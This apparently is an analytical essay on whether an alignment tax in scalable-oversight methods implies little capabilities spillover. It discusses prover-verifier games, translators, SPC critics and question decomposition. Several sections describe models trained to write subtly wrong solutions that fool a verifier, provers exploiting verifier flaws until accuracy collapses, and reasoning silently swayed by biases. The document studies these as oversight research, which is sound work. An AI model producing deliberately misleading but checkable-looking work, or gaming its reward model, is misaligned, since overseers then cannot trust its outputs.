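# Whether a measured alignment tax shows that an oversight method adds little to AI capabilities

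## What the inference claims and the terms it depends on

Scalable oversight is the area of AI safety research on supervising AI systems when people cannot easily judge the results unaided, as with a long proof or a large codebase. Models trained with its methods often do worse at the task than models trained without them. Researchers call this kind of loss an alignment tax. If a new method cuts a model's score on a mathematics test from 80 to 60, a developer who wants the strongest possible model has no obvious reason to use it, so publishing the method seems unlikely to help anyone build stronger models. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives these figures for a 2024 experiment that trained models to write solutions a weaker model can check.

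The inference matters to people who fear that safety research speeds up AI development, a concern that has been raised about scalable oversight. In *Quick thoughts on "scalable oversight" / "super-human feedback" research*, Krueger argues that developers should not aim for systems such as an "AI CEO", whose work humans cannot assess, and should stick to simpler behaviour that people feel competent to judge. From that point of view, he writes, scalable oversight looks "mostly like capabilities research". He later added that his main objection is instead that the safety of one system depends on the safety of the assistant that helped to supervise it, and nobody has yet built the first safe assistant. A loss of 20 points on a mathematics test would not address his original complaint, which concerns the range of tasks that developers can train a model to do at all.

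### Training, checking and copying a model

On hard questions, current language models write out intermediate reasoning, called the chain of thought, before answering. One common way to improve such a model is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule assigns each attempt a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the highly rewarded ones more likely. The rule can be very simple when an answer key exists. For example, Kim and Lee trained a model on school mathematics with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else.

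Much of the work people want from AI can't be checked against known answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human judges compare outputs, a second model learns from the comparisons to predict which output people would prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward. This method breaks down once the judges can no longer tell good work from bad. Scalable oversight is meant to address that problem, but its two best-known definitions describe the difficulty differently. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) presents both. Amodei and colleagues wrote in 2016 of making effective use of limited human oversight, while Bowman and colleagues wrote in 2022 of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills.

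*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) surveys proposals that include splitting a hard evaluation into parts that people can judge, and process supervision, which rewards the individual steps of a solution, whereas outcome supervision rewards only the final answer. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes the general aim as providing an accurate training reward on tasks too complex for people to understand and verify directly. This aim partly explains the suspicion that oversight methods also add to capabilities, since a developer needs the same kind of reward to train a model to do tasks that nobody could previously grade.

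A verifier is a model that scores whether a solution is correct, often as a probability between 0 and 1. Developers can use the score as a reward during training, or they can leave the solving model unchanged and apply best-of-n, which means sampling n answers to the same question and keeping the one the verifier scores highest. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, typically a smaller model on a stronger one's worked solutions. A developer can therefore benefit from a model it would never release, because a system with a poor score may still yield a good verifier or a stock of clear explanations.

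### The tax

Leike (2022), in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, defines an alignment tax as any additional cost that arises in aligning an AI system. He had taken over an alignment team at OpenAI the year before, and his categories follow the practical costs of such work:

- A performance tax is a loss of performance against an unaligned baseline.
- A development tax is the effort and expense of alignment, including researcher time, computing and payments to the people who give feedback.
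- A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to turn a pretrained model into a sufficiently aligned one.

Leike roughly guesses that developing InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with human feedback to follow instructions, cost 5 to 20% as much as developing GPT-3 itself. The pipeline took about nine months for GPT-3, but by the time he wrote, OpenAI could produce a fairly good model in three because it could reuse much of the data and code. Some of the development tax therefore goes toward data and code that the lab can use again, which a comparison of test scores doesn't measure.

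Researchers usually report a performance tax as points lost on a benchmark, a standard test set. Leike prefers to convert it into extra computation. If the aligned model needs 50% more computation at the time of use to match the baseline's performance, the tax is 50%. A model that always needs best-of-2 to match the baseline has a 100% tax, because it generates two samples per question instead of one. Leike puts the tax at 40% for a model that needs best-of-4 on a tenth of its tasks, but that counts all four samples. Counting only the three extra samples, as the best-of-2 figure does, gives 30%.

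In the opening example, if each sample had an independent 60% chance of being right, at least one of two samples would be right 84% of the time (1 − 0.4² = 0.84), and a perfect verifier would pick it out. Doubling the computation per question would then be enough to recover the twenty lost points. In practice it would probably take more, because models tend to fail repeatedly on the same questions and verifiers make mistakes. But a good enough verifier can recover at least some of the lost points, and verifiers are one product of oversight research.

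The inference needs only a simpler measure. Let *T* be the baseline's score minus the score of the model trained with the oversight method, on the same task and with the same amount of computation. If the amount of computation could differ, a developer could hide a method's loss in score by drawing more samples. In the example, *T* is 20 points. A negative *T* means the method raised performance, and *The case for a negative alignment tax* claims that RLHF does this.

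Both the size and the sign of *T* depend on the baseline. Leike compares the aligned model with the unaligned pretrained model it started from, while Kim and Lee compare theirs with a model trained only for correct answers. If the starting model in the example had scored 40, the method would show a loss of 20 points against the model trained only for correct answers and a gain of 20 against the starting model.

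Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, notes that researchers have measured the tax as a difference in benchmark scores before and after alignment, and that the damage varies across tasks. Young instead treats safety and each capability as directions in the space of a model's internal representations, and defines the tax rate as τ = ‖P_C v‖², where v is a unit vector in the safety direction and P_C v is its projection onto the subspace that the capability directions span. When τ = 0, a developer can push the model toward safety without changing its capabilities, whereas when τ = 1, every such push changes them. Both definitions describe a single model and don't cover effects on other developers or in future years.

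### Spillover

Capabilities spillover is the change in what AI developers can build that results from research on an oversight method, including its by-products and any follow-up work. Let *S* be the expected capability of the most advanced AI systems at some later date if researchers publish the work, minus the expected capability at that date if they do not:

*S* = E[frontier capability | published] − E[frontier capability | not published]

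Nobody observes both worlds, so any figure for *S* is an estimate. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) makes a "wild" guess that his own part in RLHF and early language model training at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. *S* depends on what others would have done, so even a technique that every laboratory uses has a small *S* if somebody else would have published it a month later. Krueger thinks people should treat this "someone else will" reasoning with extreme caution, because it stops applying at certain tipping points, when one researcher's choices can shift the norms of a field.

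*S* also depends on what the rest of the field can do with a result. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* (2023) describes research as a technology tree, in which each discovery makes certain later ones easier to reach, so whether a piece of research is good or bad on balance depends on the research ecosystem around it and is not inherent to the research. The same is true of its effect on capabilities. A verifier may change very little if it appears when nobody trains models on learned rewards, but an identical one could matter a great deal a few years later, even though *T* would be the same.

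Some researchers draw the distinction in their own papers. *The Expertise Problem* (2022), on training with feedback from people with specialised knowledge, states in a questionnaire about the work's risks that the work does not directly advance capabilities on any applied task. It also concedes there that further improvement in reward modeling, the training of models to predict human judgements, may bring capability gains in leading systems.

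### The inference as an argument

Nobody seems to have published the inference as an explicit argument. The closest published idea is a test that Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) proposed for safety research in general, in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. They use the term "capabilities externalities" for increases in general capability that are a side effect of improving a safety metric. They recommend that researchers first measure how much a method improves its safety metric, then how it affects correlates of general capability, such as image recognition accuracy or reward in Atari games. By this test, a method has minimal externalities if it improves the safety metric and leaves the capability measures roughly unchanged. Their worked example is anomaly detection, which means spotting unusual inputs. Detection tends to improve as image models become more accurate, but researchers can also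 improve it without substantial gains in accuracy. *Safetywashing* (2024) later gave similar advice, favouring research on properties that improve safety independently of scale.

The test examines the model in hand. Hendrycks and Mazeika do not claim that a fall in accuracy shows the research will never help anyone build a stronger model, though a reader who took their test as sufficient would have gone most of the way there. Reconstructed, the full inference needs three premises:

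1. Developers do not adopt a method for its performance if the method costs performance.
2. Nobody develops a method further if developers do not adopt it.
3. Nothing else in the research is useful for building stronger models.

If all three hold, *S* is close to zero whenever *T* is clearly positive.

The premise about adoption has the best support. Leike writes that alignment taxes hinder the adoption of alignment techniques. In a competitive market, even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive, because customers can easily switch between models accessed through an API. He points to OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with more conservative safety measures than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less use, though he adds that the products also differed in other ways. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no documented case of a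 leading laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. This fits the premise but is weak evidence for it, since laboratories do not document everything they do in training and may leave a method unused for reasons other than its tax.

Leike also describes a setting where the premise matters less, in which a laboratory uses a model for its own alignment research and so isn't competing for customers with it. If that research would cost 1% of the next system's development cost without the tax, a 1,000% tax raises it only to 11%. The laboratory could therefore use a heavily taxed method regularly, and engineers tend to improve methods they use regularly.

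A method that developers do not adopt may go undeveloped because products bring in money and engineers, and researchers prefer problems that look practical. Christiano recalls that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations, and so took no interest in the harder problems beyond that. His own career is a counterexample, since he worked on the method before it had any commercial use, partly to motivate others to work on its flaws.

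Christiano also supplies the best reason for thinking that nothing else in the research will be useful. He argues that one should generally expect incidental capabilities progress from safety research to be a small part of total progress, because safety researchers are few, are not trying to accelerate anything, and work in a field where adding people brings diminishing returns. He allows that the details of a particular case can overturn this expectation. It is a sensible starting point, but it gives the same low estimate of *S* for a method with a 20-point tax as for one with no tax, so someone who relies on it is not inferring anything from *T*.

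The estimate is open to dispute. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* counts about 50 papers on robustness in deep learning at one large conference in 2022, so one good paper was about a fiftieth of that subfield's output there. It also offers a guess that only about ten people or groups were doing robustness work relevant to very powerful AI, because most AI research is not aimed that far ahead. If that guess is roughly right, a small body of safety research could account for a large share of progress on the problems it addresses.

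As a strict deduction, the inference fails if the research yields even one useful by-product. A weaker version treats a positive tax *T* as evidence that a large spillover is less likely. This holds only if research on taxed methods leads to spillover less often than research on untaxed ones, and there are two reasons to doubt that it does.

A measured tax gives researchers a number to improve and a competitive reason to improve it. To recover the lost accuracy, they have to find out why the model lost it, and the explanation may apply to training in general, not only to oversight. Kim and Lee's paper, for example, is an attempt to remove a tax that others had measured two years earlier. A large *T* may therefore lead to follow-up research that a small one would not.

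The other reason is that the method's by-products may add to capabilities. *Confirmation bias* (2025) explains that if a weaker system can accurately judge a stronger one, its feedback could make the stronger one better, and many researchers have reported such gains from small specialised verifiers. Similarly, readable solutions from a model with a mediocre test score may still be good material for teaching people or for training another model by distillation. In the opening example, the score of 60 belongs to the model that writes the solutions. The comparison doesn't measure how useful the solutions are as teaching material, or how capable any verifier trained along the way is.

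## Training for checkable solutions and removing its accuracy cost

The scores of 60 and 80 come from an OpenAI experiment on grade-school mathematics. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to train strong language models to write solutions that people can check quickly. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a much smaller language model in place of people during training, and only afterwards tested whether people also found the solutions easier to check. They called the accuracy lost in this training a legibility tax, following Leike, a co-author.

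### What makes a solution checkable

The set-up borrows from interactive proofs in theoretical computer science, in which a powerful party supplies a proof and a weaker one checks it. Anil and colleagues had turned the idea into a training game for neural networks in 2021, but only for yes-or-no questions. In the OpenAI version, a model called the prover writes a solution *z* to a problem *x*, and a smaller verifier gives it a score *v*(*x*, *z*) between 0 and 1. The prover is checkable by the verifier if two conditions hold:

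- Completeness: on every problem, the prover's solution is correct and the verifier scores it 1.
- Soundness: the verifier scores every incorrect solution 0, whichever model of the prover's own family wrote it.

The definition needs both conditions because a verifier could meet either one alone by giving every solution the same score. If it always gave a 1, it would never reject a correct solution, and if it always gave a 0, it would never accept a wrong one. Soundness covers only the prover's own family because the question is whether one can trust a system of a certain size and training, so the verifier only has to withstand models like that one. Neural networks can't meet either condition perfectly, so the practical goal was a prover that is usually right and a verifier that rarely gives high scores to wrong solutions under the attacks tried.

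To become sound, a verifier has to train on wrong solutions that look right, so the prover has two roles, assigned by its prompt. The helpful role is rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and the sneaky role for incorrect ones that it scores highly. Kirchner and colleagues prove that if the verifier commits to a strategy first and the prover then responds as well as possible, the game is in equilibrium exactly when completeness and soundness hold. The proof assumes the prover can be any function from problems to solutions. No language model can, so the theorem motivates the training but doesn't guarantee its outcome. The proof also assumes that any solution that fits the prover's role earns more reward than any solution that doesn't, which isn't true of the reward that worked best in practice.

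### How the training worked

The authors started from a public set of school word problems with known answers and added about 100,000 examples that they had generated with ChatGPT. They split the result in half so that the prover and the verifier never trained on the same problem. A program compared final answers with the key, so nobody had to judge solutions during training. All the models came from the GPT-4 family, and in the main experiment the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining computation. Each round had three steps:

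1. The authors collected solutions from the starting prover and from the provers of earlier rounds, half of them correct and half incorrect, and trained a verifier to score the correct ones higher.
2. They held that verifier fixed and trained the prover in both roles by reinforcement learning.
3. They added the new prover's solutions to the collection and began the next round with fresh copies of both models.

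Only the collection of solutions carried over from each round to the next. An error that got a high score in one round therefore became an example of a wrong solution in the following round, and the sneaky prover could no longer use it to score highly.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary for general readers, gives an example in which Aliya is 3 years old, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The father is therefore 45. In round 1, the sneaky prover wrote that 5 times 9 is 36, which anyone who checks the multiplication will notice. By round 3, it calculated Shawna's age as 3 times 5 instead of 3 times 3, then correctly multiplied 15 by 5 to get 75 for her father's age. Every multiplication in that solution is right, so a reader can find the mistake only by comparing the solution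 with the problem.

The authors tried several rewards. In the one that did most for legibility, *V*′ is the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of the solutions sampled for the same problem. The reward *R* in the helpful role is then:

- *R* = *V*′ if the solution is correct and *V*′ is above zero
- *R* = −*V*′ if the solution is incorrect and *V*′ is above zero
- *R* = −1 if *V*′ is zero or below, whether or not the solution is correct

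For the sneaky role, the rule swaps "correct" and "incorrect". Without that swap, a correct solution that scores slightly below average earns −1, while a wrong one that scores 0.3 above average earns −0.3. The rule is designed to put a high verifier score ahead of correctness. A developer who cared only about accuracy would not train this way, and the rule may well account for some of the model's lost accuracy.

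They also tried a reward that puts correctness first, giving a solution the verifier's score if it fits its role and a fixed penalty if it does not. Training went worse under this reward. The helpful and sneaky solutions soon differed in style, and a very small classifier could tell them apart throughout training. The researchers suspect that a verifier trained on such solutions learns to recognise the style rather than the errors. Because of these problems, they ran no human tests on this variant, so it is unknown how much accuracy it would have lost at a given level of legibility.

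### The tax against two baselines

For comparison, the same prover was also trained for correct answers alone. Its accuracy rose well above the level reached in the game, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right.

To measure legibility, the team gave 75 contractors solutions from each model and 45 seconds to decide whether each was correct. The team asked them to judge the whole solution, not just the final answer. After discarding the results of four people who did no better than chance, the team had 15,983 judgements. OpenAI reports that the contractors made nearly twice as many errors on the solutions most heavily optimized for correctness as on less optimized ones. With the helpful prover's solutions, they became faster and more accurate from round to round,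 and by the end they judged these solutions as well as the starting model's. The test left out problems on which the sampled solutions were all right or all wrong, about a third of the total in each round.

Kim and Lee's figures of 60% and 80% are approximate because Kirchner and colleagues plot the accuracies without listing them. According to OpenAI's summary, the game achieved half the improvement of correctness-only training, which implies a starting accuracy of about 40%. *T* is therefore about 20 points against the correctness-only model and about −20 against the starting model, whose solutions were as legible as those of the game-trained model.

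The comparison with 80% is better for predicting adoption, because the game needs an answer key, and anyone with an answer key can train for correctness alone and get the higher score. For the same reason, the gain of 20 points over the starting model isn't evidence of spillover. Correctness-only training was already public (the paper cites earlier work that used it), so the game gave developers no accuracy on these problems that they couldn't already reach more simply. If a better method is already available, a negative *T* is no more informative about *S* than a positive one.

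The 20-point loss may also overstate how much legibility reduces accuracy. The paper points out that the model had to use a single text both to work out the answer and to explain it, so training that text to be readable may have limited the model's ability to solve the problem. It suggests that a system that kept working and explanation separate might lose little or no accuracy. It also notes that the helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, possibly because the same network was also being trained as the sneaky prover, to give wrong answers. Training two separate networks might have produced a smaller tax.

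The verifier's size also mattered. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the game produced strong accuracy but poor legibility. When it was ten thousand times smaller than the prover, training became unstable and produced weak provers with poor legibility. These runs were not tuned thoroughly, so better settings might have helped.

The two models' accuracy is also hard to compare because they differ in legibility. The correctness-only model was more legible earlier in training, so the researchers could have stopped it at a less accurate but more readable stage. They knew of no principled way to choose one. The fairest measure of the tax would compare the game-trained model with the most accurate model of equal legibility that ordinary training can produce, which would presumably score below 80%.

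There is some evidence of the same tension outside this game. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave two weaker models growing portions of the reasoning of 12 open models and measured how often the weaker models then reached the right answer. Reasoning from more accurate models tended to help less, but the correlation was only −0.39. Kimi-K2-Thinking had the third-highest accuracy and the most helpful reasoning. The study compared finished models from different developers, so it doesn't show how training any one of them for legibility would affect its accuracy. It does suggest that a model can be accurate and still produce reasoning that helps a weaker model.

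### What else the training produced

Kirchner and colleagues list three products of each round: a verifier trained on misleading solutions, a sneaky prover that writes them, and a helpful prover. The 60% figure describes only the helpful prover. The verifier is the most interesting of the three for a developer who wants higher accuracy, and the researchers tested it in several ways.

They first attacked the verifier by training new provers solely to write wrong solutions that it would score highly, and counted how many training steps each prover needed to succeed. The number grew over the rounds and was higher for larger verifiers. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size. Against one a thousandth of the size, two of the three kinds of attack kept working until round 4. The researchers acknowledge that these attacks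 are far from a complete test.

They also measured best-of-n accuracy. A better prover would raise this figure even if the verifier stayed the same, because more of the solutions would be correct. To control for that, they built each set from equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, so a verifier that chose at random would be right half the time, however good the prover. This balanced best-of-n accuracy rose over the rounds.

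The rise could reflect a better verifier, solutions that are easier to judge, or both, because each round's verifier judged solutions from the same round's helpful prover. It also doesn't show how much a developer would gain from the verifier in normal use, where the share of correct solutions varies from problem to problem and is sometimes zero. Kirchner and colleagues did not report using the verifier to choose among the correctness-only model's solutions. If doing so had raised that model's accuracy above 80%, the game would have produced a capabilities gain and a legibility tax in the same experiment. The later verifiers would have had difficulty with this task, because they had trained on legible solutions and the correctness-only model's solutions were very different by late in its training.

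One variant, which comes closer to a capabilities experiment, dropped the roles and rewarded the prover with the verifier's score alone, so the answer key was used only to train the verifier. Models trained this way usually improve for a while and then find flaws in the verifier, after which their scores keep rising while their accuracy collapses. Over repeated rounds of training the verifier on the resulting solutions, the collapse generally came later, though not at every verifier size. Larger verifiers also let the prover reach a higher peak accuracy. A learned reward that can be used for longer before accuracy collapses is useful for training on problems without an answer key, and other researchers have since built verifiers for use as rewards. Yet a small human test found no significant gain in legibility, so the version of the method with the most obvious use for capabilities had the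 least evidence of working as oversight.

The sneaky prover's errors became harder to find. When GPT-4 rated small portions of its wrong solutions, the average rating rose, though the lowest rating stayed low, so the solutions still contained a detectable flaw. Human judges also caught fewer of the errors in later rounds. That result comes from a pilot study with ten people, who saw the rounds in order over about a month, and the authors warn that practice or fatigue may have affected it. They suggest using the sneaky prover to make training examples for models that criticise other models' work, a use that would not depend on the helpful prover's score.

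### Separating the solver from the explainer

Kirchner and colleagues proposed, as future work, leaving the model's working alone and training another model to turn it into a readable proof. Kim and Lee built such a system in February 2026. A solver trained only for correct answers writes a solution *s*(*x*), and a translator τ rewrites it as a proof τ(*s*(*x*)) that a smaller verifier can check. The solver stays fixed throughout the game.

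This required a change to the definition of checkability. The original completeness condition requires a correct solution to every problem, so a solver that is right 57% of the time fails it no matter how clearly it writes. Kim and Lee require only that the verifier give a score of 1 to any proof whose answer is correct. They keep the soundness condition and add faithfulness, which requires the translator to give the same final answer as the solver. They prove that the new game is in equilibrium exactly when the translator is faithful and both conditions hold. At equilibrium, the system is therefore only as accurate as the solver, because the translator repeats the solver's answers even when they are wrong.

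The training otherwise resembles OpenAI's. A sneaky translator writes proofs of wrong answers, and is given the correct answer so that it can avoid it. The verifier learns to distinguish proofs with correct answers from proofs with incorrect ones. The faithful translator receives a fixed penalty whenever it changes the solver's answer. If it keeps a correct answer, a higher verifier score raises its reward. If it keeps a wrong answer, an above-average verifier score lowers its reward. This last rule, which is not part of the theorem, discourages the translator from making the solver's mistakes look convincing.

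Kim and Lee used Llama-2-7b-chat for the solver and translators and Qwen2-1.5B for the verifier. Both models are small, and old by 2026. They trained on 16,000 school mathematics problems and tested accuracy on 1,024 others. They also ran the ordinary game with the same models for comparison. In the table below, the figures for the GPT-4 family are the approximate ones discussed above, and *T* is in percentage points.

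| Method and models | Starting accuracy | Correctness-only accuracy | Accuracy with the method | *T* against correctness-only model | *T* against starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game, GPT-4 family | about 40% | about 80% | about 60% | 20 | −20 |
| Ordinary game, small models | 9.6% | 57.0% | 22.3% | 34.7 | −12.7 |
| Solver and translator, small models | 9.6% | 57.0% | 56.9% | 0.1 | −47.3 |

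The ordinary game kept about half of the available improvement at OpenAI and about a quarter in Kim and Lee's version. Their version differed in several ways, including the reinforcement learning algorithm, the verifier's training objective and the prompts, and it ended after four rounds because the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful one's scores. It also required the prover to write its proof without reasoning first, whereas the translator started from a finished solution. Kim and Lee say the lack of prior reasoning could have been another main cause of the tax. The comparison of 22.3% with 56.9% therefore doesn't show how much of the loss came from rewarding correctness and legibility together, and how much from the lack of prior reasoning.

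The loss of 0.1 points amounts to one problem out of 1,024. This is weaker evidence than it looks that solutions can be made legible without losing accuracy, because the design nearly guarantees a small loss. A translator that copied the solver's text word for word would score 57.0% without making anything easier to check. Showing that the tax has gone therefore also requires showing that the solutions became legible. Kim and Lee observe that the translator's proofs became shorter and more structured over the rounds, but they ran no human test.

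The training can shorten a proof by removing a step that a checker needs, as one of their published samples shows, though a single sample proves little beyond that. In the problem, people borrowed 42 books from a library yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. The round-8 faithful translator lists 42 books for yesterday, calculates 126 for today, and answers 168 without showing the addition. The round-8 sneaky translator goes through the same two steps and answers 126. To tell which answer is right, a reader has to notice that the task is to find the total and then do the missing addition. The round-0 translation was wordier but included the addition.

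The system also takes more computation to run, because a second model of the same size has to read the solver's solution and write another. If the proof is as long as the solution, the system generates about twice as much text per question, and Leike's conversion into computation would put the tax near 100%. A developer can avoid most of this by running the translator only when somebody wants to check an answer. The extra computation is then used for oversight, without reducing the product's accuracy.

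### Whether the follow-up work raised accuracy

Kim and Lee removed the tax without gaining the general insight into training that such work might be expected to yield. They removed it by leaving the solver unchanged during the game, and their best score, 57.0%, came from a solver they had already trained by an existing method. They did not need to establish why the ordinary game loses accuracy, and they leave two explanations open.

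Several other results would have counted as a general insight. If a solver trained on both the verifier's scores and the answer key had beaten 57.0% with the same data and computation, training for checkability would have improved problem-solving itself. It would also have been a general insight if the verifier could pick correct answers from several of the solver's attempts more reliably than a majority vote. Kim and Lee had sampled 16 solutions to each training problem and trained a verifier, so they had most of what this test needs, but they don't report one. Explaining the original loss of accuracy might also have qualified. If it came from teaching one network to give both right and wrong answers, for example, the lesson could apply to other training that combines opposing goals.

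Kim and Lee's result still weakens the inference's premise about adoption. If one small academic project can bring the measured loss close to zero within 19 months, at least in accuracy, the first published value of *T* is a poor guide to whether developers will adopt later versions.

Other researchers took up parts of the OpenAI work without trying to remove the tax. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of annotated errors for research on oversight, mentions the sneaky prover as a possible source of subtle mistakes but relies on other sources, including human experts. *Trust but Verify* (2026) uses prover and verifier roles through prompts alone, on multiple-choice science questions. The prover breaks its reasoning into small claims and has to justify any that the verifier challenges. These uses are close to the original purpose, and neither involves training a stronger solver.

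The clearest case of a by-product that raised accuracy is the critic for mathematical reasoning in *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). *SPC* cites the OpenAI game as an inspiration and notes that the game reduced performance. It keeps the sneaky role but drops the legible prover. A sneaky generator rewrites one correct step of a solution as an incorrect one, and a critic judges whether the step is right. The winner receives a reward of +1 and the loser −1.

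For this to work, the altered step has to be wrong, and Chen and colleagues check that without human labels. They have a solver finish the problem many times from each version of the step, and keep the pair only if the solver succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original and never from the altered version. The initial training did use human-labelled steps. After two rounds of the game, the critic's average score on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in reasoning, rose from 70.8% to 77.7%.

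Chen and colleagues then used the critic to guide other models as they solved problems. The solver writes one step at a time, and if the critic judges a step wrong, the solver rewrites it, up to five times. On the MATH500 benchmark, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct from 78.0% to 83.0%. It also raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on the reasoning of a much stronger one, from 87.7% to 92.3%. On a set of harder competition problems from 2024, the second model's accuracy fell from 53.8% to 52.6%.

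Much of this improvement was available by other means. Taking a majority vote over five answers, without the critic, gave the two solvers 82.0% and 92.2% on MATH500. Combining voting with the critic gave 85.2% and 94.0%, while combining it with an existing verifier gave 84.6% and 91.8%. Compared with the best alternative for each solver, the critic added 0.6 points for the first and 1.8 for the second. Those margins are a better guide to spillover than the original gains of about five points, because *S* depends on what developers could have done without the research. They are small but positive, and they come from a line of work that began with a 20-point tax. The tax did not deter Chen and colleagues because it applied to the legible prover, which they did not need.

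Their experiment doesn't show that training for legibility can beat training for correctness, because the solvers stayed unchanged and the critic helped them only by using extra computation on each question. Kim and Lee don't show it either, since their system at best performs as well as its own solver. Roytburg and colleagues mention a possible exception. They say that a separate 2026 paper by Lee and colleagues improved the capabilities of reasoning models by training them to produce reasoning that other models can use, but did not show whether the reasoning became more legible.

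Training a solver and a verifier together may also raise accuracy when neither has to be legible. *RL Tango* (2025) describes a method that alternates between training the two, much as OpenAI's game did, but each model helps the other improve. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) credits this kind of joint training with better solutions and verifiers that generalize better. Alternating between two models is a much older technique, so the resemblance to OpenAI's game doesn't by itself show that such gains came from the legibility research. Attributing them to that research would require the kind of acknowledgement that Chen and colleagues give, and some reason to think that the later researchers would not have found the method anyway.

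## Splitting questions into separately answered parts

Some oversight methods divide work into smaller pieces, rather than changing how a model writes up a solution as training for legibility does. A person or a model splits a hard question into subquestions, a model answers each one, and a last step combines the answers. Someone who can't judge a whole transit plan may still be able to judge one of its cost estimates.

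Overseers often want a separate copy of the model to answer each subquestion, because a model with the original question in its context can settle on a conclusion early and write reasoning that leads there. A copy that sees only a subquestion, such as when a band formed, can't tell which conclusion its answer will support, so it can't slant the answer towards one.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, an influential early version of this approach, for tasks that no person can judge directly. A person answers a hard question with the help of several copies of the current model, each of which answers one subquestion. The model then learns to produce the combined answer by itself, and the person starts again with copies of the improved model. Christiano and his colleagues openly wanted a gain in capabilities,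 hoping both to specify complicated goals better and to let AI systems perform new tasks. They also expected that solving the parts of a problem independently can be "much less efficient" than treating it as a whole, so the trained model answers without splitting the question. On five toy problems, with a hand-written program in place of the person, the model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question.

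### The accuracy cost in question answering

Later researchers kept the splitting at the time of answering, where its cost is easier to see. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested it on a model with the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3, which is now several generations old. They compared five ways of prompting it:

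- Zero-shot: the model gets the question and the answer choices.
- Few-shot: it also gets 14 example questions with their answers.
- Chain of thought: the examples include step-by-step reasoning, and the model reasons before it answers.
- Chain-of-thought decomposition: the model writes subquestions and answers them one after another, all in the same context.
- Factored decomposition: the model lists subquestions and separate copies answer them. The model inserts those answers into the subquestions that depend on them, and continues until it has what it needs. A final call reads the subquestions and answers and picks a choice.

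The researchers drew 300 multiple-choice questions from each of four sets. HotpotQA and StrategyQA questions take several steps of reasoning, OpenBookQA covers elementary science, and TruthfulQA contains questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

Nobody can observe a model's true reasoning directly, so the team looked for signs that the stated reasoning determined the answer. In one test, they cut the reasoning short at each step and checked whether the model still gave the same answer. If it did after only the first few steps, the later steps had probably made no difference. In another test, they inserted a mistake into one step, let the model continue from there, and counted how often the final answer changed.

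Two further tests introduced a bias: in one, the user suggested a wrong answer, and in the other, the correct answer to every example in the prompt was "A". The model's reasoning essentially never mentioned these influences, so a drop in accuracy meant something unstated had affected the answer. In the table, accuracies and losses are in percentage points, and a higher truncation score means the answer depended on more of the reasoning.

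| Measure | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, HotpotQA | 77.0 | 77.0 | 87.3 | 86.7 | 83.0 |
| Accuracy, StrategyQA | 71.0 | 79.0 | 87.0 | 88.0 | 83.0 |
| Accuracy, OpenBookQA | 82.0 | 88.0 | 91.0 | 90.3 | 85.7 |
| Accuracy, TruthfulQA | 61.0 | 74.7 | 78.7 | 77.3 | 75.3 |
| Average accuracy | 72.8 | 79.7 | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
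| Truncation score | – | – | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by an inserted mistake (%) | – | – | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Accuracy lost to a suggested wrong answer | 34.1 | 16.6 | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |
| Accuracy lost when every example has answer "A" | – | 7.1 | 1.2 | 2.8 | −2.1 |

Factored decomposition did best on all the faithfulness tests, though Radhakrishnan and colleagues attribute its 2.1-point gain in the last one to noise. Its tax *T* is 4.2 points against chain of thought and −2.1 against few-shot prompting. They treat few-shot prompting as the most relevant baseline, but chain of thought is again the better baseline for judging adoption, because it is simpler and more accurate than factored decomposition. With 1,200 questions, a difference of 4.2 points is probably real, while chain-of-thought decomposition's 0.4-point loss could easily be due to chance. Factored decomposition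 also makes several model calls per question, so its tax would probably be larger at equal computation.

Most of the loss seems to come from separating the contexts. Writing subquestions in a single context barely lowered the score, while answering them in separate contexts lowered it by another 3.8 points. The separation also seems to protect the model from suggestions, because decomposition in a single context left the model more susceptible to them than ordinary chain of thought did.

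This protection can outweigh the accuracy lost to decomposition. When the user suggests a wrong answer, subtracting the losses in the table from the average accuracies gives 64.7% for chain of thought and 72.6% for factored decomposition. *T* is then about −8 instead of 4.2, for the same model and method. A standard benchmark contains no misleading suggestions, so it measures only the lost accuracy.

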